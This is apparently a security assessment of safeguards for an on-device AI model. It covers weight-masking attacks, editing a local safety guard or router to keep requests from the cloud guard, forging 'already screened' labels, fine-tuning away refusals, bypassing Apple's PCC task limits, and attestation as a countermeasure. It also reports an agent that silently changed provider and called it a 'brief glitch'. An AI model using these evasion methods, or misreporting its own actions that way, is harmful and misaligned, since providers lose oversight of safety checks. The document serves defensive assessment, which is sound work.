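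Their attack, Collapse, compares the masked versions to separate what changes from what stays the same. It then uses the public model to restore the order and scale of the columns, and fine-tunes the result on the small set of examples. Zhou and colleagues tested it on BERT-Base (110 million weights), the image model ViT-Base (86 million), and two Qwen2.5 language models (490 million and 1.54 billion). The three language models each did three text classification tasks and ViT-Base sorted images into 100 classes, making ten model-task pairs.

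Two attackers who do not use Collapse serve as baselines. One has no access to the masked weights and fine-tunes the public model on the same few examples. This black-box attacker averaged 62.5% accuracy, the score to expect if the masks leaked no information. The other has the unmasked weights and averaged 91.1%. Against five published schemes and the general form, Collapse averaged between 90.0% and 90.6%. It came within three points of the attacker with the unmasked weights in all 60 combinations of scheme, model and task.

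Zhou and colleagues checked each stage of the attack on BERT-Base against the true values. They found that it had put 100% of the columns in the right order and recovered the low-rank mask almost perfectly, so its success did not come from fine-tuning alone.

Changing the mask more often can weaken the protection, because each change gives the attacker another masked copy of the same weights. Collapse uses four such copies to remove the low-rank mask.

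The results have three limits. Each accuracy score comes from a single run. The tasks were classification, and a substitute that classifies sentences as well as the original might still write worse. Tern's model, with three billion weights, is about twice the size of the largest one tested. These limits give little reason to expect the masks to protect a larger model, because the leak comes from the algebra, not the model's size.

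A more important limit is that the attacker must know a public ancestor of the model, which Collapse needs to restore the columns' order and scale. The study applies directly if Tern's maker fine-tuned an open model, as many small developers do. A model trained from scratch is better protected, at least until a related version leaks. The Gemini Nano copies online might serve as a reference for attacking a later Gemini Nano if Google built the later model from that version, though nobody has shown this.

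### A proposed extension that mixes the columns

Permutation and scaling fail because each released column still comes from a single original column. Zhou and colleagues propose a mask that blends columns together. For the same W, let the first released column be the sum of the two originals, (3,7), and the second be the first original plus twice the second, (5,11). Neither is a multiple of an original column. For X = [1,1], the processor returns [10,16]. The TEE has the mixing coefficients, so it computes 2 × 10 − 16 = 4 and 16 − 10 = 6, which recovers [4,6].

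The full extension keeps the sparse and low-rank masks and mixes rows as well as columns, so the TEE also has to disguise X before releasing it. In the experiments, each column mixes with only one other, so undoing the mask still takes little computation.

Collapse averaged 62.2% against the extension over nine model-task pairs, compared with 89.7% against the best earlier defence. The black-box reference for the same pairs is 62.4%, so on average the masked weights did not measurably help the attacker.

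But the results varied widely around the average. On one sentiment task, the smaller Qwen model reached 66.9% with the masked weights, compared with 51.2% for the black-box attacker, while the image model did much worse with the masked weights than without them. A real attacker could train both substitutes and keep the better one. Taking the higher score in each of the nine pairs gives an average of 65.6%, about three points above the reference. Some of that difference is probably chance, because each figure comes from one run.

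The larger problem is that nobody adapted the attack to the new defence. Collapse relies on columns keeping their directions, and the extension removes that property, so the extension could be expected to do well. Zhou and colleagues ran the old attack with its old settings, and they say that they make no claim of general security. ArrowCloak also did well against the attack it was built to stop, but it was broken after about a year. The extension is an interesting proposal, but it still lacks its most important test, which is against an attack adapted to it.

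GroupCover and *Amulet* (2025) fall outside the four kinds of mask. GroupCover blends larger groups of columns, chosen by similarity, but Zhou and colleagues point out that a public ancestor may help an attacker guess the groups. *Amulet* claims a mathematical proof that its masked model reveals nothing about the original weights, and it needs only two exchanges with the TEE per run. A proof is better evidence than surviving a few attacks if it covers the relevant attacker. Someone attacking a phone assistant may have a public ancestor, and sees the masked file and the inputs and outputs of many runs.

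### What masking costs

The lightweight masks are fast only compared with running the whole model in the TEE. Zhou and colleagues built a prototype and timed one of BERT-Base's 12 blocks on a 768-token input.

| Scheme | Preparing the mask | GPU arithmetic | Moving data | Recovery in the TEE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArrowCloak | 67 ms | 6 ms | 390 ms | 461 ms | 923 ms |
| All four masks combined | 62 ms | 5 ms | 321 ms | 467 ms | 856 ms |
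| Proposed extension | 139 ms | 5 ms | 312 ms | 447 ms | 903 ms |

The GPU computation took about 5 milliseconds. Almost all the remaining time was spent moving data in and out of the TEE and removing the masks. At 903 ms per block, the 12 blocks would take nearly 11 seconds, for a model about a thirtieth the size of Tern's. The prototype ran in Python and passed data through a general-purpose channel, so a product could be much faster. The figures are more useful for comparing the schemes than for predicting performance on a phone, and they show that the extension takes about as long as ArrowCloak. The timings do not include a run entirely inside the TEE, so they cannot be used to calculate how much time masking saves.

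Huang and colleagues report a smaller slowdown for ArrowCloak. It added 46% to the running time of the same arrangement without masks, and recovery in the TEE took about 41% of the total time. In both sets of figures, the TEE is the bottleneck, so a faster GPU would help very little.

Masks take up little secure memory (3,072 numbers for the rank-2 mask), but changing them is harder. Each time the TEE refreshes a mask, it has to process every weight in the matrix again, starting from a copy that only it can read. For a model with billions of weights, frequent changes would keep the TEE, the smallest and slowest part of the device, steadily decrypting and re-masking weights.

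### Protections that run inside the app

Few app developers can put their own code in a phone's TEE, so many will consider software-only defences. In their July 2026 survey, Huang and colleagues judge the existing protections to be partial, each with real drawbacks in speed, memory or ease of deployment.

| Protection | What it achieved | What it cost |
|---|---|---|
| ModelObfuscator: disguises the model's structure and weights | Cut structural similarity to the original to 0.67 | About 1% more delay, about 20% more memory, and 3.2 to 59.8 MB added to the app |
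| DynaMO: splits the true weights between paired operations | Cut the share of weights that an attacker extracted from 98.76% to 52.52% | 28.1% more memory |
| MMGuard: ties the model to one app and checks it for changes | Made stolen or altered models unusable | Model start-up 50–69% longer, by 449 ms on average; worked on 37 of 43 apps |
| THEMIS: hides a watermark in the model | Marked models in 327 of 403 apps, so that an owner can recognise a stolen copy | Up to 12.76% lower accuracy when training labels are missing |

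Obfuscation cannot fully protect a model, however well it is engineered, because the scrambled model must still perform the original calculation when a legitimate user runs it, and an attacker can watch that happen. DynaMO's developers built it because they found that ModelObfuscator was vulnerable to this, but even DynaMO let the attacker extract about half of the weights.

MMGuard's key and integrity checks run in the app, so someone who controls the phone can remove them. Watermarks may help the owner prove theft but do not prevent it, and a thief who converts the model to another format or filters its answers can weaken the evidence.

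Huang and colleagues see deployment as the main obstacle to TEE-based protections. A provider needs support across many model formats, software frameworks and chips, and phones still have no widely used TEE system that lets developers run models without special work. Isolating the whole model avoids the leaks that masking allows but depends on the same support, which the later section on isolated execution discusses.

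NNSplitter, another case from the survey, shows how a protection can look stronger than it is. This sparse mask hides about 0.002% of a model's weights in secure hardware, and without them accuracy fell to 10%. That figure measures only how well the exposed part works if a thief runs it unchanged. When Zhou and colleagues tested the mask, the exposed models averaged 39.6% accuracy when used directly as a starting point and 90.5% after their attack. A vendor that cites a low score for the masked file should also be able to say what an attacker scored after trying to repair it.

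Most of the survey's evidence comes from image classifiers, and Huang and colleagues say that security research on other kinds of on-device model has barely begun. The memory figures in particular may not apply to language models. If a phone can only just hold a three-billion-weight model, using 20% more memory could prevent the model from running.

### Secret weights and unaltered behaviour

Encryption and masking are meant to keep the weights secret. Integrity means that the assistant still behaves as its maker intended, and a product can have either secrecy or integrity without the other.

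The readable models on Apple's sealed system volume have integrity protection but little secrecy. A provider could even publish its weights and still sign them so that software can detect an altered copy.

Masked computation can have the opposite weakness, because it can keep the weights secret without protecting the results from tampering. The study by Zhou and colleagues assumes that the attacker may try to learn the weights but that the main processor always returns the correct product. An attacker who wants to change the model's behaviour could return a wrong one. In the first example, suppose the processor returns [12,24] instead of [12,12]. The TEE undoes the scaling and the swap as usual and gets [8,6] instead of [4,6], and the recovery step does not detect the error. Some designs add a check on the returned results. According to Huang and colleagues, a scheme called TSQP includes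 an integrity monitor, and another, TEESlice, sends its work to the GPU over channels that the TEE can verify.

Very small edits can change a model's output. Besides the 16-byte edit described earlier, Agyemang and colleagues reversed the signs of 64 bytes in the last layer of a model that predicts whether someone will use a widget. Every test input switched from "not engaged" to "engaged". Both edits needed a jailbroken virtual iPhone. These were tiny classifiers, and changing 64 bytes is unlikely to retrain a language model. But a local guard is often a small classifier with a similar last layer, and encrypting only the language model would not protect the guard.

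A rule that weights must never change also won't work for every model. Eleven of the bundles in the Core ML census, all copies of three models, have a setting that lets software retrain them on the device to adapt to the user. Agyemang and colleagues observe that nothing distinguishes such an update from tampering. Tern's maker could avoid the problem by shipping fixed weights and checking them against a signed hash. That check would help a user whose phone is intact but whose download has been altered, but an attacker who controls the client could remove it.

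Keeping the weights secret helps safety somewhat, because an attacker who cannot read them will find it harder to train out the refusals or find inputs that get past the guard. But Pastuszak's test showed that someone can send their own requests to a model without ever seeing its weights. An assessor of Tern should therefore record separately who can read the local model, who can change it, and who can call it without going through the guard.

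## Finding out what a changed guard or router can do

Anyone who controls the phone can change Tern's local guard and router, so an assessor needs to know what each change would achieve and whether the provider would notice. The assessor can find out by making one change at a time to a test copy of the app, sending the same requests through each version and comparing what arrives at the server.

Suppose one user makes 100 requests in a week. An unaltered guard marks 82 as ordinary, 14 as doubtful and 4 as prohibited. Sixteen of the 100 are too long for the local model: 12 ordinary, 3 doubtful and 1 prohibited. The router escalates every doubtful request and every long one to the server, unless the guard has refused it. The server therefore receives 26 requests, the phone answers 70 and the guard refuses 4. The table shows what the server would receive after each of six changes.

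| Change on the phone | Requests that reach the server | How they differ from normal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | |
| Guard always reports "ordinary" | 16 | They include one that the guard should have refused |
| Threshold for "doubtful" raised | 19 | Fewer are borderline |
| Router never escalates | 0 | Nothing arrives |
| False "already screened" label added | 26 | The label looks the same as a true one |
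| Conversation history left out | 26 | Each looks like the start of a conversation |
| Local model's weights replaced | 26 or more | Any extra ones are requests whose local answers the guard flagged |

### Changes that keep requests on the phone

If the guard always reports "ordinary", 84 of the 100 requests stay on the phone, and their only remaining safeguard is the local model's trained refusals. The other 16 go to the cloud because of their length, and the cloud guard checks them as usual.

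Raising the threshold is harder to notice. Suppose Tern's classifier gives each request a risk score, and the new threshold lets 9 of the 14 doubtful requests pass as ordinary. Two of those 9 are long and reach the server anyway, so the number reaching the server falls from 26 to 19. The guard still refuses the worst requests and escalates some others, so a quick test of the app might not reveal the change.

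Real products store such thresholds on the device. On their virtual iPhone, Agyemang and colleagues found the thresholds for Apple's American English text filter in a settings file beside the models. The filter treats a message as promotional only if its score reaches 0.85. The file also had space for written rules, but the lists were empty, so nothing in the filter catches what the model misses. The researchers did not report changing the threshold, and a spam filter matters less than a safety guard, but what a guard lets through can also depend on a single editable number.

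A router that never escalates sends the server nothing to inspect, because the local model can answer without the server's authorization. The server also has no count of the requests handled on the phone, so it cannot check whether the phone escalated a normal share of requests. The app could report its totals, but an altered app can report false ones.

With Firebase AI Logic, Google's service for adding local and cloud models to apps, developers set the routing in the app's code. On Android, they specify a routing mode. In Apple apps, they name a primary and a secondary model, according to Firebase's *Configuration options for hybrid experiences in Apple apps*. On Android, each response also includes whether the device or the cloud produced it, according to Firebase's *Configuration options for hybrid experiences in Android apps*.

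According to Firebase's *Monitor costs, usage, and other metrics*, its dashboard shows developers the request volume, errors, delays and token counts for each app's cloud requests, but no data for on-device requests. By default, the service also stores the prompts and answers from cloud requests. If an attacker switches an app to its local model, the dashboard therefore has no record of the local requests, and the app looks the same as one whose developer chose the device-only mode.

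Firebase requires developers to use App Check from 2 November 2026, but that does not make a phone send a request.

### Changes that mislead the server

The next two changes are more useful to someone who wants answers from the cloud model, which is far more capable than the local one.

Some providers may skip the cloud guard to save money when the app reports that it has already screened a request. The server then receives the full text but relies on a label that the phone wrote. If the label is false, a dangerous request reaches the strongest model unchecked. Tern avoids this by having its cloud guard check every request, whatever the label.

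Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, tested a similar kind of trust in a home automation system. AI agents on a Mac, a phone and a small computer controlled lights and switches by sending each other messages, and each sender filled in its own name, the time and an identifier. All 100 commands from honest agents had complete records. But the software that passed the messages along also accepted commands with no sender, commands with a false sender and old commands sent again. Complete records from honest agents are therefore not evidence that a system would reject forged ones.

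Zhan and colleagues recommend signing messages, which would stop an outsider without the key. Signing would help Tern less, because an altered app may be able to use the genuine app's key to sign a false label.

Leaving out the conversation history misleads the server in a different way. Suppose someone spends five messages telling the local model when a neighbour leaves home and returns, then asks which evening would be best. The cloud guard needs the earlier messages to identify what the question is about, because the question looks harmless on its own.

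The app usually controls the conversation history. On Android, Firebase joins the earlier messages of an on-device chat into a single text, so the local model cannot distinguish the user's words from its own. Firebase recommends the cloud-only mode for conversations. A server that handles every turn could keep its own copy of the history and detect missing turns. In a cascade like Tern, the missing turns may have stayed on the phone, so the server has no copy of them to check against.

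Missing history is also a poor sign of tampering because a developer might design an app to send only the latest message, either to save money or to protect privacy. The cloud guard can still treat a message that depends on missing context as doubtful and request the earlier ones. An altered app could then invent some, but the guard would at least have avoided judging the message without context.

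### How Apple Intelligence chooses between the device and PCC

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, traced requests through Apple's software on macOS 15.5 and confirmed that iOS 26.2 uses the same design. A background program called modelmanagerd decides whether a request goes to Private Cloud Compute (PCC). If the request does go to PCC, another program, privatecloudcomputed, checks the server's attestation and sends the request. Apple does not tell the user which model it chose, and the researchers found no setting that restricts Apple Intelligence to local models.

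They also tested which features used PCC on macOS 15.4:

| Area | Local model | PCC |
|---|---|---|
| Writing Tools | Proofread; rewrite; make friendly, professional or concise | Summarize; key points; list; table; custom instruction |
| Mail | Automatic preview summary | Summarize; smart reply |
| Images | Image generation; custom emoji; photo cleanup | None |

The study is inconsistent about where automatic mail summaries are processed. Its table lists them as local, but according to its text, once a user enables Apple Intelligence, Apple summarises all their emails and so sends them to PCC. The table is probably more reliable because it records the features separately. Apple has released new operating systems and on-device models since macOS 15.4, so an assessor should repeat the test on the current version.

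In this table, whether a request goes to PCC or the local model depends on the feature. Summarising a shopping list used PCC, while rewriting a threatening letter would have used the local model. Dittmar and colleagues did not report testing whether risky wording changes the route, so their results give no reason to count Apple's router as a safeguard that escalates risky requests.

Apple's local guard may not be connected to the router either. According to 9to5Mac, researchers from RSAC, the organisation behind the RSA security conference, think an app's call to the on-device model most likely passes through two filters. One checks the request and the other checks the answer, and the call fails if either finds unsafe content. If the researchers are right, disabling the filters would not change the traffic to PCC, because a flagged request would never have gone there.

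On a research Mac with two system protections turned off, Dittmar and colleagues bypassed Apple's usual features and sent their own prompts straight to privatecloudcomputed. PCC responded, which let them build a general chatbot from a service that Apple offers only for particular tasks. The restriction to those tasks depended on the client, so changing the client removed it, but this did not remove the limits on the number of requests, which ran on Apple's servers.

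### Editing the weights of a deployed model

Replacing the guard's weights can have the same effect as making it always report "ordinary". Replacing the local model's weights changes the answers. If Tern's guard still checks those answers, it may flag more of them and escalate more requests, so this change could increase traffic to the server. An attacker can avoid the extra traffic by also disabling the guard.

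The clearest public test of a small change to a deployed model is the 16-byte edit that Agyemang and colleagues made on a jailbroken virtual iPhone. The edit reversed seven of eight outputs. The researchers saw no check on the weights when the model ran, and a restart restored the original.

The 16-byte edit replaced nearly 8% of the weights file, which is only 208 bytes long. The same share of Tern's language model would be about 230 million weights. An edit's effect also depends on its location. When the researchers overwrote the files that describe how the phone may retrain the model, the output did not change, because the model does not use those files to make predictions.

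The researchers also succeeded in altering only two models, both small and built for a single task, and the edits required control of the boot process. They loaded the models themselves and saw the wrong predictions, but did not see a live system service act on one. They decided not to report the missing check to Apple because exploiting it requires control of the device.

The missing check is the part of the experiment most relevant to Tern, whose guard sits outside the seal, where anyone with root access can alter it. Agyemang and colleagues suggest comparing each weights file with a known hash when the software loads it, which would have caught all their edits. The check would take almost no time for a small guard and somewhat longer for a language model of a gigabyte or more. Like the signed hash discussed earlier, it would not stop an attacker who controls the client.

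### Losing the model's trained refusals

Further training can remove refusal behavior from a model's weights. Anyone with a usable copy of Tern's model can retrain it on another computer, then put the altered weights back on the phone or run them elsewhere. None of these steps involves the server.

*TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for models whose weights an attacker can change, counts tampering as successful only if the model answers more unsafe requests and keeps most of its general ability. Without the second condition, a badly damaged model could look dangerous because it never refuses, even if its answers are too poor to help an attacker. An assessor of Tern should likewise measure refusals and the quality of the answers.

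Developers can also weaken refusals by accident. *TamperBench* notes that fine-tuning an aligned model for a harmless purpose can make it start giving harmful answers again. If Tern's maker fine-tunes its model to write better emails, it should retest the model's refusals before release. Otherwise, an assessor might later mistake the maker's error for tampering.

Some researchers have tried to make refusals survive further training, but *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that simple attacks can defeat such defences. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead describes filtering dangerous material out of the data before training, which leaves the model with less dangerous knowledge to output if its refusals are removed.

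The filtered models appeared to resist more hostile fine-tuning than earlier studies had tried in attempts to draw out dual-use biology, which is knowledge that can help both medicine and weapons development. This comparison is approximate because the studies used different models, data and training settings. Filtering is still the more promising option for a local model because it does not depend on the attacker leaving a safeguard in place. But it has to happen before the model's main training, so a small developer would need to choose a model whose maker had already done it.

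### How close public tests have come

No public study appears to have tested a deployed safety router on a rooted device. This is based on a few searches of research papers, so an unpublished or obscure test may exist. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026), a survey of voice agents that run partly on devices, treats coordination and fallback between device and cloud as security-sensitive, but describes the evidence from deployed voice agents as limited.

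There is more evidence about guards. Users have recovered local safety rules from released software, including the image-filter instructions that Willison described. Researchers have evaded Apple's local filters without altering the device, according to SecurityWeek's *Apple Intelligence AI Guardrails Bypassed in New Attack*.

The closest test of a deployed guard involves SafetyCore, an Android service that Google introduced in November 2024. Its model examines images on the phone, and Google Messages blurs those the model classifies as containing nudity. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025), of the company Skyld AI, copied the model from a Pixel 6 and used the copy to make small changes to three harmless images. Google Messages then blurred all three. They write that the same approach can stop the app from blurring explicit images, but for ethical reasons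 they did not show an example.

This attack required no change to the recipient's phone. According to Guyomard and colleagues, all Android devices share the same SafetyCore model, so a copy taken from the attacker's own phone can help defeat the guard on the recipient's. A new version of the model may stop the altered images from working, though the attacker can copy that version too. Tern's maker therefore has a reason to keep the guard's weights secret even if the language model is already public. The result may not carry over fully to text, because small changes to images are easier to hide than changes to words.

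SafetyCore has no router, but *GateDrain* (2026) tests one in a research system that keeps a request on the device if the local model is confident enough and otherwise sends it to the cloud. The attack changed the inputs but not the software. In its strongest form, it cut the local model's accuracy from 73.1% to 28.8% and moved nearly all requests to the cloud. Its purpose was to overload the cloud service, whereas someone trying to avoid a cloud guard would want to keep requests on the device.

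*GateDrain* is still useful for judging Tern because it shows how much a router can depend on the local model. If a cascade routes by confidence, replacing the model's weights can change the route even when the router's code stays the same. An assessor who checks only that the code is intact could miss the change.

### Which signs a provider could notice

A provider is most likely to notice an altered client if the client still uses the cloud. Suppose Tern sends its local guard's verdict with each request. The server can keep a copy of every released guard, run the matching version on each request and compare the verdicts. In the first example, where the guard always reports "ordinary", 4 of the 16 requests would have the wrong verdict, and with the raised threshold, 2 of the 19 would. A few mismatches could come from an outdated app or small differences between chips, so the comparison is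 more useful over many requests. It would also expose some false "already screened" labels, although a provider that runs its guard on every request no longer needs the label.

A sudden increase in traffic is another sign, and would let the server detect an attack like the one in *GateDrain*. Apple's limits did interrupt the heavy use of PCC by Dittmar and colleagues. If someone publicly distributes an altered copy of Tern, the maker can also examine it to find out which parts have changed.

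Logs inside the app may not show a change of route. When Zhan and colleagues gave the agent on their phone more data than its model could hold, the agent's software switched to Anthropic's cloud service. The messages between agents looked the same as before, the user received no notice, and the agent described the event as a "brief glitch". The researchers found the switch only by monitoring the network. Their description of the phone lists Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is also a cloud model, so the agent may have moved from one cloud provider to another rather than from a local model to the cloud.

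Network monitoring can detect extra cloud requests, but not requests that should have gone to the cloud and did not. A phone that sends nothing may have an altered router, or its owner may be offline, on holiday or asking only easy questions. Suppose Tern has a million users and 1,000 of them have disabled escalation. If a fifth of the others do not need the cloud in a given week, about 200,800 accounts send nothing, and only about one in 200 of those has been altered. If only 1% of honest users send nothing for two months, the share over that period rises to about one in 11, so acting on silence alone would still mostly punish honest users.

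Privacy protections make this kind of comparison harder. PCC hides users' network addresses behind a relay and uses tokens meant to prevent Apple from linking requests to accounts. Apple can still limit how many tokens a device obtains, but it is not supposed to be able to follow one person's requests over time. A provider that wants similar privacy will have to judge each request mostly on its own, and is unlikely to notice when a particular user's risky requests stop arriving.

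## Checking the device by attestation and isolated execution

An altered copy of Tern can send the server the same words, labels and version number as the genuine one. Attestation adds signed evidence, which the app cannot simply write for itself. Isolated execution moves part of the assistant to a place that the main operating system cannot read or change.

### One attested request, step by step

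Suppose Tern's local guard marks the question about two heart medicines as doubtful and the router escalates it. In outline, attestation then works like this:

1. The server sends the app a challenge, which is a random value that it has never used before.
2. The app combines the challenge with the request and computes a hash of both.
3. The phone signs a statement containing the hash, using a private key that its protected hardware never releases.
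4. The app sends the server the request, the signed statement and a chain of certificates. Each certificate is a signed statement about a key, and the chain leads back to a root key that the vendor publishes.
5. The server checks the signatures, makes sure the vendor has not revoked any certificate in the chain, and compares the challenge and hash with its own copies. It then reads the evidence about the phone and the app, and decides how to treat the request.

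The server has to check the attestation. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* warns developers not to check it on the phone, because a compromised system could make the check accept anything.

The one-time challenge prevents an attacker from reusing an old statement. Suppose Tern's server doesn't use one, and a phone passes attestation on Monday, before its owner alters the app. The altered app can then attach Monday's statement to every later request. With a challenge, the server rejects the old statement because its challenge value doesn't match the new one. A time limit alone is weaker, because a ten-minute limit still lets an attacker reuse a statement for ten minutes.

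The hash binds the evidence to one request. Without it, someone could obtain a fresh, genuine statement for the note to the landlord and attach it to a dangerous question. Tern's hash should therefore cover everything the server relies on, including the conversation history and the guard's label. If it covered only the latest message, an altered client could change the label unnoticed.

Binding shows only that the data did not change after the app handed it over for signing. An altered app that can still obtain a valid statement can therefore bind that statement to a false label.

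According to Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server*, every signed request carries a counter value that must be higher than the last one the server accepted. If the last value was 41, a copy of that request fails, while a new one with 42 can pass. Apple also advises checking that the signing key does not already belong to another user.

### What the three services report

Google offers two attestation services on Android. With Play Integrity, Google evaluates the evidence and returns a verdict. Key Attestation has the phone produce a certificate describing a key and the device's state, and the developer's server interprets the certificate.

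With Apple's App Attest, an app first creates a key in the Secure Enclave, the isolated security processor in Apple devices, and Apple confirms that the key belongs to a valid copy of the app on genuine hardware. The app then signs later requests with this key, without contacting Apple each time. According to Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026), the key survives app updates but is lost when the app is reinstalled or a backup is restored.

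| | Play Integrity | Key Attestation | App Attest |
|---|---|---|---|
| App | Whether the app and its certificate match a version distributed by Google Play | Name, version and signing certificate, as reported by Android | Developer and app identifier; from version 27 of iOS, also the app's version and how it was distributed |
| Boot state | Depends on the label; the device label requires a locked bootloader and a certified system on Android 13 or later | Lock status, one of four boot states, and a hash of the data that the boot check protects | On a Mac, whether two system protections were on |
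| Hardware | Whether this is a genuine, certified Android device | Whether the key is in software, a TEE or a separate security chip | Genuine Apple hardware, with the key in the Secure Enclave |
| Limit stated by the vendor | A device with only the basic label may be a proxy for another | No claim about the hardware if the chain does not end in Google's root key | Cannot definitively identify a compromised operating system |

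Play Integrity's labels differ greatly in what they require of a device. According to Google's *Integrity verdicts*, even a device with an unlocked bootloader can receive the basic label. On Android 13 and later, the device label requires hardware-backed proof that the bootloader is locked and the operating system is the manufacturer's certified version, and the strong label also requires a security update within the last year. On Android 12 and earlier, the strong label requires proof of boot integrity but no recent update, so a server that treats the label the same on every Android version may trust some very outdated phones.

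A provider that requires only the basic label gets little protection from tampering. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* confirms that a rooted phone can receive this label. Google also cannot guarantee that requests from such a phone originate there, because the phone may be relaying them from a virtual copy of Android.

Key Attestation gives the server more detail. According to Google's *Key and ID attestation*, its four boot states are:

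- green, for a system that the manufacturer's key verifies
- yellow, for a system that the owner's own key verifies
- orange, for an unlocked bootloader
- red, for a failed check

The app's identity is less certain. Google describes it as the Android platform's "belief" about which apps may use the key. The server therefore relies on the hardware to attest that the phone started an approved system, and on that system to identify the app making the request. If an attacker gains root access after the phone has started, the system can misidentify the app even though the hardware's attestation is still true. The certificate also describes the device as it was when it created the key, so an old certificate is poor evidence of the phone's current state.

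For protecting the key, Google considers TEEs highly resistant to remote attack but only moderately resistant to direct attack on the hardware. It rates StrongBox, which keeps keys in a separate security chip, as highly resistant to both. The difference matters more when the attacker is the phone's owner, who can take the phone apart, than when the attacker is malware.

App Attest has a similar weakness after startup. Apple's *DeviceCheck* states that App Attest "can't definitively pinpoint a device with a compromised operating system" and recommends using it as part of a wider risk assessment. App Attest is strongest against someone who alters an app, signs the altered copy with a different developer account and runs it on an otherwise normal iPhone, because the server can reject the copy for having the wrong developer identifier.

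### Desktop computers and browsers

Attestation is much less complete on desktops, where people have most easily copied Gemini Nano. Play Integrity requires the Google Play Store and Google Play services. On PCs, it covers Google Play Games, where a label means that the app is running in an approved Android emulator. An assistant in Chrome on an ordinary Windows computer cannot use that label.

Apple extended App Attest to Macs in macOS 27. Each attested Mac key carries a policy requiring full security mode, which checks the operating system at startup, and System Integrity Protection, which guards system files and blocks unauthorised code. Apple tells developers to trust a Mac key only if the encoded policy exactly matches one value.

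In its 2026 talk, Apple gives the example of someone who turns off System Integrity Protection, then alters both the app and Apple's attestation software. The evidence that reaches the server still shows the protection was off. A desktop version of Tern could use that evidence to refuse such a Mac access to its most capable cloud features.

App Attest is designed for apps and some kinds of app extension. For an assistant on a web page, proof that the browser is genuine would not be enough, because users can change the page's code with the browser's developer tools. A provider with both an app and a website should also check whether the website offers the same cloud model without attestation, because an attacker could then use the website instead.

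### Gemini Nano on unlocked phones

At least one of Google's local AI services, the summarisation service in its ML Kit machine-learning tools for apps, "does not support devices with unlocked bootloaders," according to documentation quoted by Android Authority. An app on such a phone receives a feature-not-found error.

The quoted rule covers one service, so a developer should check the current documentation for any others. It also mentions only unlocked phones, so it does not specify how the service treats a phone in the yellow state, which is locked but runs a system signed with its owner's key.

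Tern gains nothing from this exclusion, because it downloads its own model and runs it with its own software. Tern's maker could refuse to send the model to phones that fail attestation, but an attacker could still download it to a phone that passes and try to copy the weights from there, or use a copy that someone else has published.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

When a product description mentions attestation, an assessor should ask which of four claims the evidence supports, because the mention alone may suggest that the provider has verified its safeguards.

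| Claim | Support from deployed services |
|---|---|
| This is a genuine device | Direct support from all three, within the limits above |
| This is the original app | Direct support from Play Integrity and App Attest; Key Attestation relies on Android's report |
| This guard is loaded | No direct support |
| This guard judged this prompt | No direct support |

Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* describes the original-app claim as a check for the developer's "unmodified binary", meaning the program that Google Play recognises. Tern downloads its guard and weights after installation, so this claim does not cover them. Key Attestation's boot hash does not cover them either.

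A provider can still support the other two claims indirectly. Suppose Tern's program is written to check the guard against a signed hash at every load and to run the guard on every prompt. If the phone is genuine, the operating system is intact and the program is the original, the program will presumably do both. The provider then has good reason to believe the program's report that version 12 of the guard marked a prompt as doubtful.

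That case depends on the operating system staying intact while the app runs. An attacker with root access could leave Tern's installed program untouched and change its memory after it has checked the guard. Google's reasons for giving a device no label include signs of rooting and of interference with an app's calls, so the service may catch some of these attacks. But an attack that hides those signs may go undetected.

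The indirect case still helps protect ordinary users from repackaged copies of Tern, since the server can recognise a copy that fails the app check. It is much weaker against a skilled owner, who may be able to change what the guard does while keeping a valid attestation. Either way, it covers only requests that reach the server.

### Proving that the guard ran

A stronger design would run the guard in isolation and have it sign a record of each decision. For the question about heart medicines, the record would contain the server's challenge, the guard's verdict, a hash of the prompt, and a hash of the guard's code and weights. The signing key would be available only inside the isolated area, and a certificate would link the key to the phone's hardware. A server that recognised the guard's hash could then confirm that this guard had produced this verdict for this prompt.

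Such a record would directly support the two claims that can only be inferred for deployed services. But it would still have gaps. Someone could give the guard a harmless prompt, collect the signed approval, and then give the local model a different prompt. According to Huang and colleagues, on-device AI in general has a related requirement to keep the input intact all the way from the user to the model. They say a break anywhere along that path can make the system treat altered data as legitimate.

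To close the gap, the local model would have to accept only prompts with a matching approval and run in isolation too. Otherwise an attacker could call it directly, as Pastuszak did with an encrypted Core ML model. The record would also have to cover the conversation history. If the guard checks answers as well, each released answer would need its own record.

When the cloud server can read a request, these checks offer little advantage over running the guard on the server. A signed record is more useful when the server should not see the text. For instance, Tern could send the server proof that the guard had approved a private request, without revealing the request, and receive permission to keep using the local model. The permission would restrain an attacker only if the isolated model enforced it.

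Cryptographic proofs can also show that a particular model produced a particular result, without relying on secure hardware. Producing a proof normally takes far more computation than running the model, so a small guard is a more realistic candidate than Tern's language model. Even a perfect proof would cover only the prompt it was generated for, so the problem of swapped prompts would remain.

### Leaked keys and how vendors replace them

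Attestation also fails if an attacker obtains a key that is supposed to stay in protected hardware. The attacker can then sign a false statement that a rooted phone is locked and genuine, and the signature will be mathematically valid.

Android's older system made this risk harder to contain. According to Google (2019), manufacturers of devices with Android 8.0 or later had to install a Google-supplied batch attestation key in the factory. Google listed accidental disclosure, mishandling and suspected extraction as reasons for revoking these keys. It found the revocation method built into the certificates too inflexible, and now publishes a central list that servers can check.

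Google treats leaks as a continuing problem in this older system. It learns of them from researchers' reports, keys found on social media and other public sites, and analysis of attestation data. It typically revokes a leaked key's certificate within several days of finding the leak, but may wait longer if it can securely give the affected phones new keys. The timing also depends on how many phones are affected.

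The delay matters because an attacker can use the key throughout it. Suppose a key leaks on 1 March, and Google discovers the leak on 20 March and revokes the certificate on 24 March. A server that downloads the revocation list once a day may accept false statements until 25 March, and one that never checks the list will keep accepting them after that.

Google's main fix is Remote Key Provisioning, which supplies phones with attestation certificates over the network. These certificates expire sooner than factory ones, and Google can revoke a single device's key without affecting others. Phones that launch with Android 16 support only this method. For Android 15, support is optional according to one page of Google's documentation and mandatory according to another. Google states that the known type of key leak does not affect the new system, but this claim is about key handling and does not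 rule out every flaw in a phone's hardware.

Replacing keys can also break honest clients. Phones that use remote provisioning moved to a new Google root key by 10 April 2026, while older phones with factory keys still use the old one. A server that recognises only one of these roots will reject genuine phones that use the other.

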